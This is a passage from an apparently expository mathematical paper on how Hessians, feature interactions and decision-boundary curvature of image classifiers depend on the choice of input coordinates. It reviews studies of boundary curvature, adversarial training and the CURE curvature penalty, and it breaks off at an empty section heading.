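The same construction can flatten several outputs at once. If the gradients of a classifier's ten logits are linearly independent at an image, the logits and enough of the original pixel values to complete the set can serve as coordinates near that image. When a classifier applies a linear layer to the code of a normalizing flow, the code is already a coordinate system that flattens every logit everywhere, since each logit is a linear function of the code.

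### Replacing the Hessian with any symmetric matrix

We can also choose coordinates that turn the Hessian at a regular point p into any symmetric matrix A. Write g for the gradient at p, and let

φ(y) = y + (g / 2‖g‖²) (y − p)ᵀ(A − H)(y − p)

This map leaves p in place, and its Jacobian there is J = I. The Hessian of its k-th component is ∇²φ_k = g_k(A − H)/‖g‖². Substituting into the transformation law gives

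H̃ = H + Σ_k g_k²(A − H)/‖g‖² = A

because the g_k² add up to ‖g‖². The signature is therefore as arbitrary as the eigenvalues. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where H has eigenvalues −1 and 1, setting A = I produces the coordinates

x₁ = y₁ + (3/26)s², x₂ = y₂ + (2/26)s², where s = (y₁ − 2) − (y₂ − 3)

To second order, the function then curves upwards equally in every direction.

A single change of coordinates can turn the Hessian at each image in a finite test set into any symmetric matrix we choose, provided that none of the images is a critical point. Around each image, we multiply the quadratic correction by a smooth function that equals 1 near the image and falls to 0 within a distance ε. The correction is then of order ε² and its first derivatives are of order ε, so the whole map remains invertible for small enough ε. The pixel values of the test images and the gradients there stay the same, but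 the average Hessian norm over the test set could take any nonnegative value.

### How much bending this requires

These are existence proofs. Their maps depend on the gradient and Hessian of the particular network, and nobody would choose them as coordinates for photographs. The proofs show how much a map must bend to produce a given effect, but not how much a realistic change of coordinates would alter a measured value.

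The gradient term along v is at most κ‖∇f‖‖Jv‖², where κ is the bending of φ at the point. To make the Hessian zero, this term must cancel H along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue, which requires κ ≥ ‖H‖/‖∇f‖. The map above, with A = 0, has exactly this bending, so the ratio ρ = ‖H‖/‖∇f‖ from the size test is the smallest bending that can make the Hessian zero. Gamma encoding, for example, bends far too little to do this to the loss of the standard network that Srinivas and colleagues measured, at least at a typical image.

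The same bound gives a weaker version of Sylvester's law for regular points. Suppose k eigenvalues of H are greater than κ‖∇f‖. On the span of their eigenvectors, uᵀHu exceeds κ‖∇f‖‖u‖² for every non-zero u. If Jv = u, the gradient term lowers this value by at most κ‖∇f‖‖u‖², so vᵀH̃v is still positive and H̃ has at least k positive eigenvalues. By the same argument, if k eigenvalues of H are below −κ‖∇f‖, H̃ has at least k negative eigenvalues.

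For gamma encoding and that network, the threshold κ‖∇f‖ is far below the average Hessian norm, so the signs of the few very large eigenvalues would not change. The theorem does not guarantee the signs of the many small ones, so a count of all positive and negative eigenvalues is much less reliable than a statement about the largest.

### Restricting the changes of coordinates

More of the Hessian survives if we allow only certain changes of coordinates. In the table, "blockwise" means that the features fall into groups, such as the three colour channels of each pixel, and the map transforms each group separately. H_BC is the part of the Hessian with rows in group B and columns in a different group C.

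| Change allowed | New Hessian | What survives | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth change, at a critical point | JᵀHJ | Signature | Eigenvalues, trace, size of determinant |
| Any smooth change, at a regular point | JᵀHJ plus the gradient term | Nothing | Everything |
| Isometry, x = Qy + b with Q orthogonal | QᵀHQ | Eigenvalues, trace, determinant | Individual entries |
| Affine, x = By + b | BᵀHB | Signature, flat boundaries | Eigenvalues, trace, size of determinant |
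| Componentwise, x_k = φ_k(y_k) | Off the diagonal, φ_i′φ_j′H_ij | Zeros of mixed partials | Diagonal entries, eigenvalues, signature |
| Blockwise | Between groups, J_BᵀH_BC J_C | Zero blocks between groups, and the rank of every such block | Entries within groups, individual entries between groups |

An isometry preserves distances. Examples include flipping an image and, with suitable scaling, the cosine transform in JPEG compression, which describes each 8 × 8 block of pixels by the strengths of 64 wave patterns. An isometry changes the Hessian from H to QᵀHQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Since Qᵀ = Q⁻¹, the two Hessians have the same eigenvalues. But an isometry may not preserve interactions. For example, rotating the axes by 45° turns x₁x₂ into (y₁² − y₂²)/2, whose mixed partial derivative is zero.

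Affine changes include standardization, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 for every pixel value, the second derivatives with respect to the standardized values are 1/16 of the originals. Affine changes add no gradient term to the Hessian, so Sylvester's law applies at every point. A flat boundary aᵀx + c = 0 also stays flat, because substituting x = By + b gives another linear equation. The tensor rule holds for every function only when the change is affine. The functions f = x_k show this. Each has a zero Hessian, so the tensor rule gives zero in the new coordinates, but the actual Hessian is ∇²φ_k, which is zero for every k only if φ is affine.

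### Interactions under componentwise changes

When each feature has its own relabelling, J is diagonal with entries φ_k′, and the only non-zero entry of ∇²φ_k is φ_k″ in position (k, k). The gradient term therefore affects only the diagonal:

H̃_ij = φ_i′φ_j′H_ij for i ≠ j
H̃_ii = (φ_i′)²H_ii + φ_i″ ∂f/∂x_i

Since φ_i′ and φ_j′ are never zero, a mixed partial is zero in the new coordinates exactly where it was zero in the old ones. Its sign also stays the same if both relabellings are increasing, as logarithms and gamma encoding are.

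A nonlinear change of each input's scale can change the size of a mixed partial and the ranking of interactions by size. Suppose two white pixel values and two dark ones stored at 0.1 have equal mixed partials with respect to light intensity. The slope of the sRGB curve is about 2.27 at white and 0.155 at the dark value, so with respect to stored values, the white pair's mixed partial is about 215 times as large as the dark pair's. A researcher who ignores interactions below some threshold could therefore treat the pairs alike when using light intensity but keep only the white pair when using stored values. A mixed partial of exactly zero stays zero on both scales, but a smoothed network's estimated mixed partials are rarely exactly zero.

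Dividing by the slopes removes the dependence on scale. The slope ∂f/∂x_i gains the same factor φ_i′, so the ratio

r_ij = H_ij / ((∂f/∂x_i)(∂f/∂x_j))

is the same under every componentwise change. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), it is 1/(3 × 2) = 1/6 in the original coordinates and 6/(6 × 6) = 1/6 in logarithms. Replacing the output f by an increasing function s(f) changes r_ij to r_ij/s′ + s″/(s′)², which has the same form for every pair of features. The ranking of pairs by r_ij at a given input therefore survives increasing rescalings of the output as well. The drawback is that the ratio becomes unstable when either slope is close to zero.

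*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) studies functions that map blocks of latent variables, the hidden quantities behind an observation, to data such as images. It proves that the Hessian of each output is block diagonal at every input exactly when the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one block. If the mixed partials between blocks are zero everywhere, the derivatives with respect to one block do not depend on the others, and integrating them recovers the sum. Any change of coordinates that acts on each block separately, even a nonlinear one, preserves this additive form, so the Hessian stays block diagonal.

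### Interactions under blockwise changes

Switching from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness mixes the three channels within each pixel but not across pixels. J is therefore block diagonal, with one 3 × 3 block for each pixel, and ∇²φ_k is zero outside the block that contains feature k. The block of the new Hessian for two different pixels B and C is J_BᵀH_BC J_C. Because J_B and J_C are invertible, this block has the same rank as H_BC, so it is zero exactly when H_BC is zero. So whether two pixels interact does not depend on the colour space, wherever the change of colour space is smooth.

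Statements about individual channels may not survive the change. For example, H_BC might have a single non-zero entry, between the red channel of one pixel and the green channel of another. After the change, its rank is still 1, but all nine entries may be non-zero. Within a pixel, the gradient term can create or cancel interactions between channels, much as it created one when x₁ + x₂ was written in polar coordinates.

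*Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) uses a similar distinction for scenes made of several objects. It groups latent variables into slots, one per object, and assumes that variables interact more weakly between slots than within them. Its proofs also cover equivalent generators that differ by a linear change of coordinates within each slot. Such a change can remove a mixed partial within a slot, as the 45° rotation did, but it cannot make two non-interacting slots interact.

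### Hessians with zero gradient by construction

Another way to avoid the gradient term is to take the Hessian, at each input x, of a function that has a critical point there. A simple example is the squared change in a logit, (f(x′) − f(x))², as a function of x′ with x fixed. It has a minimum at x′ = x, where its Hessian is 2∇f∇fᵀ. This matrix obeys the tensor rule at every x, even where ∇f(x) ≠ 0.

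The usual choice for classifiers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p_c(x) be the predicted probability of class c, and define

D(x′) = Σ_c p_c(x) log(p_c(x)/p_c(x′))

D is zero at x′ = x and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. Let A be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. The second derivatives of D with respect to the logits form the matrix M = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. The chain rule gives the Hessian at x′ = x:

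F = AᵀMA + Σ_c (∂D/∂z_c) ∇²z_c = AᵀMA

The sum vanishes because every ∂D/∂z_c is zero at that point. F is the Fisher information matrix of the predictions, pulled back to the input through A. In new coordinates A becomes AJ, so F becomes JᵀFJ at every input. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text in a language model. It stresses that AᵀMA is the exact Hessian of the divergence, even though computing it takes only first derivatives of the network.

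Within one linear region of a ReLU network, F equals the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, but only in pixel coordinates and affine functions of them. Suppose a two-class network with a single input x and logit z = x gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, so that x = log 9 ≈ 2.2. F and the loss Hessian are both 0.09. With respect to log x, F becomes 0.43 by the tensor rule, but the loss Hessian becomes 0.21 because it also gains a gradient term of −0.22.

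The gradient term depends on the label, but it cancels when we average over labels weighted by their predicted probabilities. The average gradient of the loss is then −Σ_c ∇p_c, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. F is the same weighted average of the loss Hessian.

But F does not depend on the logits' second derivatives ∇²z_c, because the formula multiplies them by the gradient of D, which is zero at x′ = x. The same is true for any smooth comparison of the outputs at x and x′ that is smallest when they agree. Subtracting the linear part of f keeps the second derivatives, since f(x′) − f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀ(x′ − x) has a critical point at x and its Hessian there is H, but this function depends on the coordinates because the displacement x′ − x does.

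F thus measures how sensitive the predictions are. It has no negative eigenvalues, so its rank determines its signature.

Several methods use F to limit or measure changes in predictions. *Bayesian Optimization with Fisher Information Geometry* (2026) searches for good inputs to an unknown function and uses F to define a trust region that the next step must stay within. To second order, this limits the change in the model's predictions rather than the distance in input space. *FishBack* (2026) applies the same formula to a hidden layer's activations to estimate how much intervening on them will change a transformer's output. Virtual adversarial training uses F to find the small perturbations that change a prediction most.

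Scores computed from F can still depend on the coordinates. Liu and colleagues rank the tokens in a prompt by their influence on the next prediction, using a score motivated by the trace of F. The trace is proportional to the average divergence after small random displacements with no preferred direction. In other coordinates, these displacements generally do have a preferred direction, so the trace is not invariant. To save computation, the score uses only the most sensitive direction of the final hidden state, which accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Finding that direction and measuring a token's effect along it both depend on how length is defined, so changing the coordinates of the hidden state or the embeddings could change the ranking of tokens.

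## Measurements of decision-boundary curvature in trained networks

The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where their logits are equal and no other logit is larger. Every point on it satisfies F = 0, where F = f_i − f_j. Researchers measure the boundary's curvature near real images because it affects how easily a small perturbation can change the label. This curvature depends on both the gradient and the Hessian of F, so the transformation law determines how it changes with the coordinates.

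### Curvature from the gradient and the Hessian

In this section H is the Hessian of F. Let a point move along the boundary with position γ(t). F stays at zero along the whole path, so its derivatives with respect to t are also zero. The first derivative gives ∇Fᵀγ′ = 0, which means that the tangent directions are those perpendicular to the gradient. The second gives

γ′ᵀHγ′ + ∇Fᵀγ″ = 0

Now choose the path in which the boundary meets the plane containing the gradient and a unit tangent v, and let the point travel at speed 1. Its acceleration γ″ is then parallel to the gradient, and the length of γ″ is the curvature of the path. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the boundary curvature along v, up to sign:

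K(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

The formula for K gives the correct curvature for a sphere of radius R. If F = ‖x‖² − R², the gradient 2x has length 2R on the sphere and H = 2I, so K = 2/(2R) = 1/R in every tangent direction. Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of K, so a study that reports signs needs a convention.

In d dimensions the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, including the largest and smallest values of K. To compute them, let n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ be the unit normal and P = I − nnᵀ the matrix that removes the normal component of a vector. The eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖ are the principal curvatures, plus one zero with eigenvector n. The mean curvature is the average of the d − 1 principal curvatures.

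Boundary curvature does not depend on how we express the output. Multiply F by any smooth positive function h(x), which leaves the boundary where it was. At points where F = 0, the gradient becomes h∇F and the Hessian becomes

hH + ∇h∇Fᵀ + ∇F∇hᵀ

The two extra terms contribute nothing to vᵀHv because ∇Fᵀv = 0, and the factor h cancels in the ratio. The ratio therefore stays the same under any increasing rescaling of F that keeps zero at zero. It also stays the same when logits are replaced by probabilities, because p_i − p_j = p_j(e^F − 1), which is F times a positive function.

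Changing the input coordinates is different. Let w be a direction in the new coordinates, with Jw tangent to the boundary in the old ones. The transformation law gives

K̃(w) = ((Jw)ᵀH(Jw) + ∇Fᵀq(w, w)) / (‖Jᵀ∇F‖ ‖w‖²)

where q is the acceleration vector used in the size test. The gradient term would vanish at a critical point of F, but there the curvature formula divides by zero, and the boundary may not even be a smooth surface. The boundary x₁x₂ = 0, for example, consists of two lines that cross at the function's only critical point. Every measurement of boundary curvature therefore takes place at a regular point of F, where the tensor rule generally fails.

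### A hyperbola that becomes a straight line

Take the boundary x₁x₂ = 6 at the point (2, 3). With F = x₁x₂ − 6, the gradient is (3, 2), of length √13, and the unit tangent is v = (2, −3)/√13. Both off-diagonal entries of H are 1 and the diagonal is zero, so vᵀHv = −12/13. The curvature is

|K| = 12/(13√13) ≈ 0.256

which corresponds to a circle of radius 3.9.

In logarithmic coordinates the same boundary is y₁ + y₂ = log 6, a straight line with zero curvature. Its unit tangent is w = (1, −1)/√2. With the matrices from the earlier worked example, the tensor part contributes wᵀJᵀHJw = −6 and the gradient term contributes +6, so they cancel.

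A second classifier might have the boundary 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 12, the tangent line to this hyperbola at (2, 3). Logarithms reverse the comparison between the two classifiers:

| Boundary through (2, 3) | Size of curvature in x | Size of curvature in log x |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ = 6 | 0.256 | 0 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 12 | 0 | 0.707 |

A ranking of classifiers by the size of their boundary curvature can therefore depend on the coordinates. But these two boundaries touch at (2, 3), and near that point the straight line stays in the region where x₁x₂ ≤ 6. A change of coordinates cannot move it to the other side of the hyperbola.

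The Hessians give the same result. If two boundaries touch at a point, we can scale their functions to have equal gradients there, so that F₁ − F₂ has a critical point and its Hessian transforms as a tensor. In this example, the signed curvature of the hyperbola minus that of the line is −0.256 in x and −0.707 in logarithms, so the coordinate change affects its size but not its sign. This result has limited use because the boundaries of two separately trained networks rarely touch at the points where researchers measure them.

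### Curvature and depth

An early study of boundary curvature, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016), used networks with random weights, as a baseline for trained ones. Poole and colleagues placed a linear classifier on the last layer of a deep tanh network, so the boundary was a flat hyperplane in that layer's activations, and measured the boundary's curvature in earlier layers. The inputs and hidden layers were 1,000 units wide. To find boundary points, they started from random inputs and used gradient descent to bring the classifier's score to zero. They computed principal curvatures from the projected Hessian, and some of these grew exponentially with the number of layers between the measurement and the classifier.

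All of this curvature comes from the gradient term. Let z be the activations of the last layer, and write the score as F = βᵀz − β₀. F is linear in z, so its Hessian with respect to z is zero, and its Hessian with respect to the input is

Σ_k β_k ∇²z_k

In this experiment, z is a valid set of coordinates for the input because each layer is a smooth, invertible map onto its image. This holds because tanh is smooth and strictly increasing, and a random square weight matrix is invertible with probability 1.

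We can follow the build-up of curvature one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes tanh(h), where h = Wx + b and x is the activity of the layer before. Let g and H_after be the gradient and Hessian of F with respect to the layer's output, and let D be the diagonal matrix of slopes tanh′(h_i). The Hessian with respect to x is

H_before = WᵀD H_after DW + Wᵀ diag(g_i tanh″(h_i)) W

The tensor part carries back the curvature from later layers, and the gradient term adds new curvature from the bend in each tanh. The Hessian is zero at the classifier, so without the gradient term it would stay zero back to the input.

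This does not make the result an artefact, because Poole and colleagues set out to compare two stated coordinate systems, the input and the last layer, to test the idea that deep networks "disentangle" curved surfaces into flat ones. In their experiment, the boundary was flat in the last layer's coordinates and, in deep networks, exponentially curved in the input's. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the boundary is complicated in its own right, since the same set of inputs is a plane in the last layer's coordinates.

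The formula also applies to trained image classifiers, which usually end in a linear layer. Their boundary Hessian is again a sum of feature Hessians weighted by the last layer's weights. But a trained network may discard information before the last layer, and then its final features cannot serve as a full set of coordinates for the image.

### Mostly flat boundaries with a few curved directions

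In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured decision-boundary curvature in two trained convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), using 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. For each image, they found the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted label and computed the principal curvatures of the boundary at the corresponding point. Most were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards one sign.

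They then collected the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images and used a singular value decomposition to find the patterns these directions shared. The leading patterns were small, localized stripes, and the boundary was also unusually curved along them near images outside this set. Noise within the space spanned by the first 200 patterns caused many more errors than noise outside it.

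Adversarial perturbations also had a large component in this space. Their projection onto it was 64% as long as the full perturbation for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise. The noise figure is expected, because the space spans 200 of 3,072 dimensions and √(200/3072) ≈ 0.255. For the difference between two images, the projection was only about 10% as long as the full difference.

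The bias in sign was strong enough to detect adversarial images. The sign of the mean curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. The paper's text and table give opposite signs for the two groups, possibly because the detection algorithm subtracts the logits in the opposite order from the definition. On ImageNet, a version of the detector with an adjustable threshold exceeded 95% accuracy for GoogLeNet, but it became less accurate as the perturbations grew, which Fawzi and colleagues attribute to its reliance on local geometry.

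Anyone can check the detector's success rate on these networks and attacks by counting correct decisions. But the same rule might not work on a Hessian computed in other coordinates. A nonlinear change of coordinates adds a term to the Hessian that depends on the gradient. Because the mean curvature averages thousands of mostly small values, this term could change its sign.

A theorem in Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, explains why shared curved directions matter. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images when added to them. Measure lengths in units of the distance from an image to the boundary. Suppose that near almost every image, and along most directions in some m-dimensional subspace, the boundary curls around the image with curvature at least K. Then there is a universal perturbation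 of length roughly

1/(K√m) + 1/√K

and a random vector of suitable length from the subspace is likely to be one. Greater curvature allows a smaller perturbation because the boundary comes round to meet it.

This theorem's assumption about curvature and its conclusion about perturbation length are both stated in pixel coordinates. Whether two images receive the same perturbation also depends on the encoding. If we add a fixed stripe to stored sRGB values, light intensity changes more where the image is bright, so the change differs from image to image, and directions that are shared exactly in stored values are shared only approximately in light intensity.

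Jetley and colleagues used a simplified version of these measurements. For each class, they pushed images to the boundary with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They then estimated the Hessians of F at the boundary points from finite differences of gradients, averaged them, and took the eigenvectors of the average.

Strictly, they measured the curvature of the score near the boundary rather than the curvature of the boundary. To save computation, they left out the projection P, so their eigenvalues include the score's second derivative in the normal direction, which does not measure the boundary's shape. Replacing F by s(F), with s(0) = 0, leaves the boundary in place but rescales this derivative and adds s″(0)‖∇F‖² to it. Their algorithm also does not divide by the length of the gradient.

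They based their main conclusions on experiments that altered images. Steps in either direction along the most positively curved eigenvectors moved more and more images into the target class. Steps along the most negatively curved eigenvectors moved images out of it, and steps along flat ones had little effect. When they projected images onto only the most curved directions, the networks kept much of their accuracy. Adversarial perturbations also lay largely in these directions. They inferred that the features that make a network accurate also make it vulnerable.

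They obtained similar accuracy curves using only directions extracted from DeepFool perturbations, which require just first derivatives. Some of the agreement may come from the missing projection, since a smallest perturbation points along the boundary's normal. The accuracy tests still show that the networks rely on relatively few directions in pixel space, whether or not the boundary is curved along them.

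### Adversarial training and architecture

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training set, on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. For the curvature analysis, they trained networks with the ELU activation, which equals t for positive inputs t and e^t − 1 for negative ones. Its second derivative exists everywhere except at zero, so they could compute Hessians without finite differences.

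For each test image, they first searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The main curvature analysis covered 50 images and 10 such directions per image. They also measured boundary points between pairs of test images and curvature within random subspaces.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial images and between ordinary test images. The difference from ordinary training was larger in subspaces that contained the adversarial directions than in random ones. Curvature is positive when the boundary curls around the image. At every boundary point, some principal curvatures were positive and others negative. The boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended to have negative mean curvature close to test images. In the paper that introduced their curvature penalty, Moosavi-Dezfooli and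 colleagues had already reported that adversarial training reduces boundary curvature.

The two architectures had similar curvature profiles, and Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than the architecture. Their evidence that training has an effect is stronger than their evidence that architecture does not. Both architectures are convolutional ResNets, in designs published in 2016 and 2020, and the curvature comparison for the larger one used only 10 images and 8 directions. Paiton and colleagues used a single random seed for each CIFAR-10 network because five seeds had given similar results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

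Some of the flattening may follow from the greater distance to the boundary. If a boundary curves around an image, its radius of curvature at the closest point must be at least the distance to that point, because otherwise another boundary point would be closer. Positive curvature at the closest point is therefore at most 1 divided by the distance.

The accuracy figures give a rough idea of these distances. Perturbations of length 0.1 reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 95.25% to 51.43%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 90.83% to 65.4% at length 0.5 and 36.33% at length 1. The typical distance was therefore slightly more than 0.1 for the first network and between 0.5 and 1 for the second, so positive curvature at the closest point could not typically exceed about 10 for the first and 1 to 2 for the second. This limit does not apply to negative curvature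 or to the boundary between two test images, so it cannot explain the whole effect.

A different measure of complexity, based on the geometry of sets of nearest neighbours, gives the opposite ranking. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, found that robust models have more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because a boundary can curve only slightly at each point and still follow a complicated route between the classes.

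### The dispute over projected Hessians

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier studies calculated boundary curvature incorrectly, and describe their own solution as "uniquely correct". They use the implicit function theorem to write the boundary locally as a graph, x_d = g(x₁, …, x_{d−1}), and compute its curvature from the derivatives of g. Poole and colleagues used the projected Hessian PHP/‖∇F‖. The two methods agree for tangent directions. The appendix to Paiton and colleagues' 2026 paper derives the Hessian of F divided by ‖∇F‖, up to sign, as an intermediate step toward the graph formula.

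The paper's main evidence is a test on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature should be 1/R. The paper lists the average error of each formula for nine combinations of dimension d and radius R. For the projected Hessian, the errors include 5 for d = 2 and R = 0.1, 0.2 for d = 5 and R = 1, and 0.01 for d = 10 and R = 10. All nine equal 1/(dR), which is exactly the error that results from counting the zero eigenvalue of the normal direction as a principal curvature. The other d − 1 eigenvalues are correct, so the test reveals no error in the formula that Poole and colleagues used.

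The paper is right about a formula it takes from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which was also published in Fawzi and colleagues. This version writes the projection as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without first scaling the gradient to length 1. That matrix leaves tangent vectors unchanged but does not remove the normal direction. On a sphere, this only adds one wrong eigenvalue. On most other surfaces, H also mixes normal and tangent directions, so the error can affect all the eigenvalues. The curvature along a chosen tangent v is still correct, because vᵀHv/‖∇F‖ needs no projection.

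Even so, the errors in the table do not match the printed formula. For a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions, the formula gives eigenvalues of 1 and 9, an average error of 4, but the table lists 24, so the code seems to have tested something other than that formula. A mistake in a printed formula also does not show that the original experiments contained it.

The graph formula in the 2026 paper has a misprint of its own. Differentiating F(x, g(x)) = 0 twice gives, with subscripts for partial derivatives,

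g_ij = −(F_ij + F_id g_j + F_jd g_i + F_dd g_i g_j) / F_d

The printed version has F_jd g_j in place of F_id g_j, so it is not symmetric in i and j, although a matrix of second derivatives must be. The sphere test cannot detect this error because the mixed partials of ‖x‖² are all zero, but a test on a tilted ellipsoid could. The misprint does not affect the result if one first rotates the axes so that the last one points along the gradient, because the first derivatives of g are then all zero at the point of interest. The paper recommends a rotation for numerical stability but does not specify this one.

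Comparing a formula with a surface of known curvature can reveal all of these errors. A correct formula can still give different curvatures for the same boundary in different coordinates. For a circle of radius R, it gives 1/R in Cartesian coordinates and zero in polar coordinates, where the circle is the straight line r = R. The graph construction also provides coordinates that flatten the boundary, since replacing x_d by y_d = x_d − g(x₁, …, x_{d−1}) turns the boundary into y_d = 0.

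### Flatness and pixel distance

Paiton and colleagues treat the boundary as a surface in pixel space with Euclidean distance. Their comparisons between networks are meaningful given that choice. An adversarially trained network's boundary bends less per unit of pixel distance, which is relevant to attacks whose size is also measured in pixel distance. The boundary would not necessarily be flatter if images were described in other coordinates.

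A change of coordinates φ preserves the sign of the boundary curvature K(v) along a unit tangent v whenever |K(v)| > κ, where κ measures the bending of φ in the same units as curvature. This holds because the gradient term shifts K(v) by at most κ before the final rescaling of lengths. For logarithms at (2, 3), κ is 0.5 and the hyperbola's curvature is only 0.256, so this condition does not guarantee that its sign is preserved.

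Gamma encoding bends each channel separately, which allows a finer estimate. Up to sign, the shift is the average of n_kκ_k over the pixel values, weighted by v_k². If all 3,072 components of the normal have similar magnitudes, each is about 0.018 in magnitude. The shift is then at most about 0.045 for a mid-grey image, where κ_k is 2.5, and 0.27 for the darkest values on the curved part of the sRGB scale. It should be much smaller along directions that involve many pixels, because the components of the normal have different signs and tend to cancel.

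A curvature shift of 0.045 corresponds to a radius of about 22, which is over 20 times the typical distance from an image to the boundary in either of the networks for which Paiton and colleagues reported accuracy. Real normals are less even, so the curvature will shift more in some directions. Boundaries would probably still be nearly flat in most directions when measured in light intensity instead of stored values, but the signs of the smallest curvatures would not be reliable. The estimate does not cover coordinates that mix many pixels.

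The choice of distance also affects where researchers measure the curvature, because the boundary point closest to an image in stored pixel values is generally not the closest in light intensity. Recomputing the curvature at the same point in new coordinates therefore shows only part of the change. To repeat the experiment fully, researchers would also have to search for the closest boundary point in the new coordinates.

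Measures of a boundary's size also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates the area of a boundary from the volume of a thin layer around it. The method samples points at random and uses an adversarial attack to check whether each is close to the boundary. In experiments with convolutional networks on three image datasets, networks with smaller boundaries classified test images more accurately. The relationship was less consistent for fully connected networks. Curvature affects the volume only as the layer becomes thicker, and Burfitt and colleagues suggest that future work could measure it by comparing several thicknesses. Both the layer's thickness and the boundary's area depend on how distance is defined, so a change of coordinates that stretches some parts of the input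 space more than others could alter the ranking of networks.

The 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues also contains a result that does not depend on coordinates. They tested whether a continuous path can join two images that a network assigns to the same class without leaving that class. Using CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, they tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, including pairs in which one member was an adversarial image or perturbed noise. They found a path every time, checking each one at sampled points. A smooth change of coordinates keeps these paths continuous and does not change the class of any image, so the paths would still connect the same images within the same class.

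They also found that a weighted average of two images from the same class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more images usually did not. This result does depend on the coordinates, because averaging stored pixel values and averaging light intensities produce different images.

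## Training experiments with curvature penalties

Adversarial training flattens both the decision boundary and the loss. This flattening might make the networks robust, or it might be a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training networks to have small input Hessians without showing them adversarial images. Their method, CURE (curvature regularization), computes its curvature penalty in stored pixel values, so it favours networks with low curvature in those coordinates.

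### How CURE works

Let H be the Hessian of the loss ℓ at a training image, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. CURE starts from the sum of their squares, which is the squared Frobenius norm of H, the sum of the squares of all its entries. For a CIFAR-10 image H has over nine million entries, so the method estimates the sum from Hessian-vector products. If the components of z are independent standard normal variables, the average of zzᵀ is the identity, and therefore

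E‖Hz‖² = E(zᵀH²z) = trace(H²) = Σλ_i²

A finite difference of gradients, with step h, replaces each product Hz.

Random directions would be wasteful, because only a few eigenvalues are large and most directions miss them. The gradient is a better guide. The average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector, ignoring sign, was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial images, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the vector of signs of the gradient's entries scaled to length 1. The penalty is

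L_r = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

and training minimizes ℓ + γL_r, where the weight γ absorbs the missing factor 1/h². The team fine-tuned ordinary networks in this way for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. Although it acts on one direction per image, the full Frobenius norm also fell during training.

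The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of length 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by 0.03 of a level. If the step length instead refers to images scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 7 levels, close to the 8-level attacks in the experiments. The second interpretation fits the paper's stated aim of measuring curvature at the scale of adversarial perturbations.

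### The bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

The theoretical case for the penalty is a theorem about a classifier with two classes. The classifier errs once the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 for the logistic loss. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the remaining margin, g the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive, and u its unit eigenvector. If the loss equals its second-order expansion, the smallest perturbation r* that causes an error satisfies

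(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

For the lower bound, a perturbation of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². The perturbation cannot cause an error until the increase reaches c, so setting this expression equal to c and solving for α gives the left-hand side. For the upper bound, a step of length α along u or −u, whichever raises the loss, increases it by exactly |gᵀu|α + ½να². Setting this increase equal to c and solving for α gives the length of a perturbation that causes an error.

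Suppose c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and |gᵀu| = 0.5. With almost no curvature, the smallest perturbation that fools the network has a length between 1 and 2. With a curvature of ν = 4, the length is between 0.5 and 0.59. Both bounds also fall as the gradient grows, so the theorem supports lowering the curvature only when the gradient stays the same.

The theorem holds in any coordinates, but its interpretation depends on which ones are used. The length of r* depends on how distance is defined, and a loss that is quadratic in stored values is generally not quadratic in light intensity.

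### Results on CIFAR-10 and later tests

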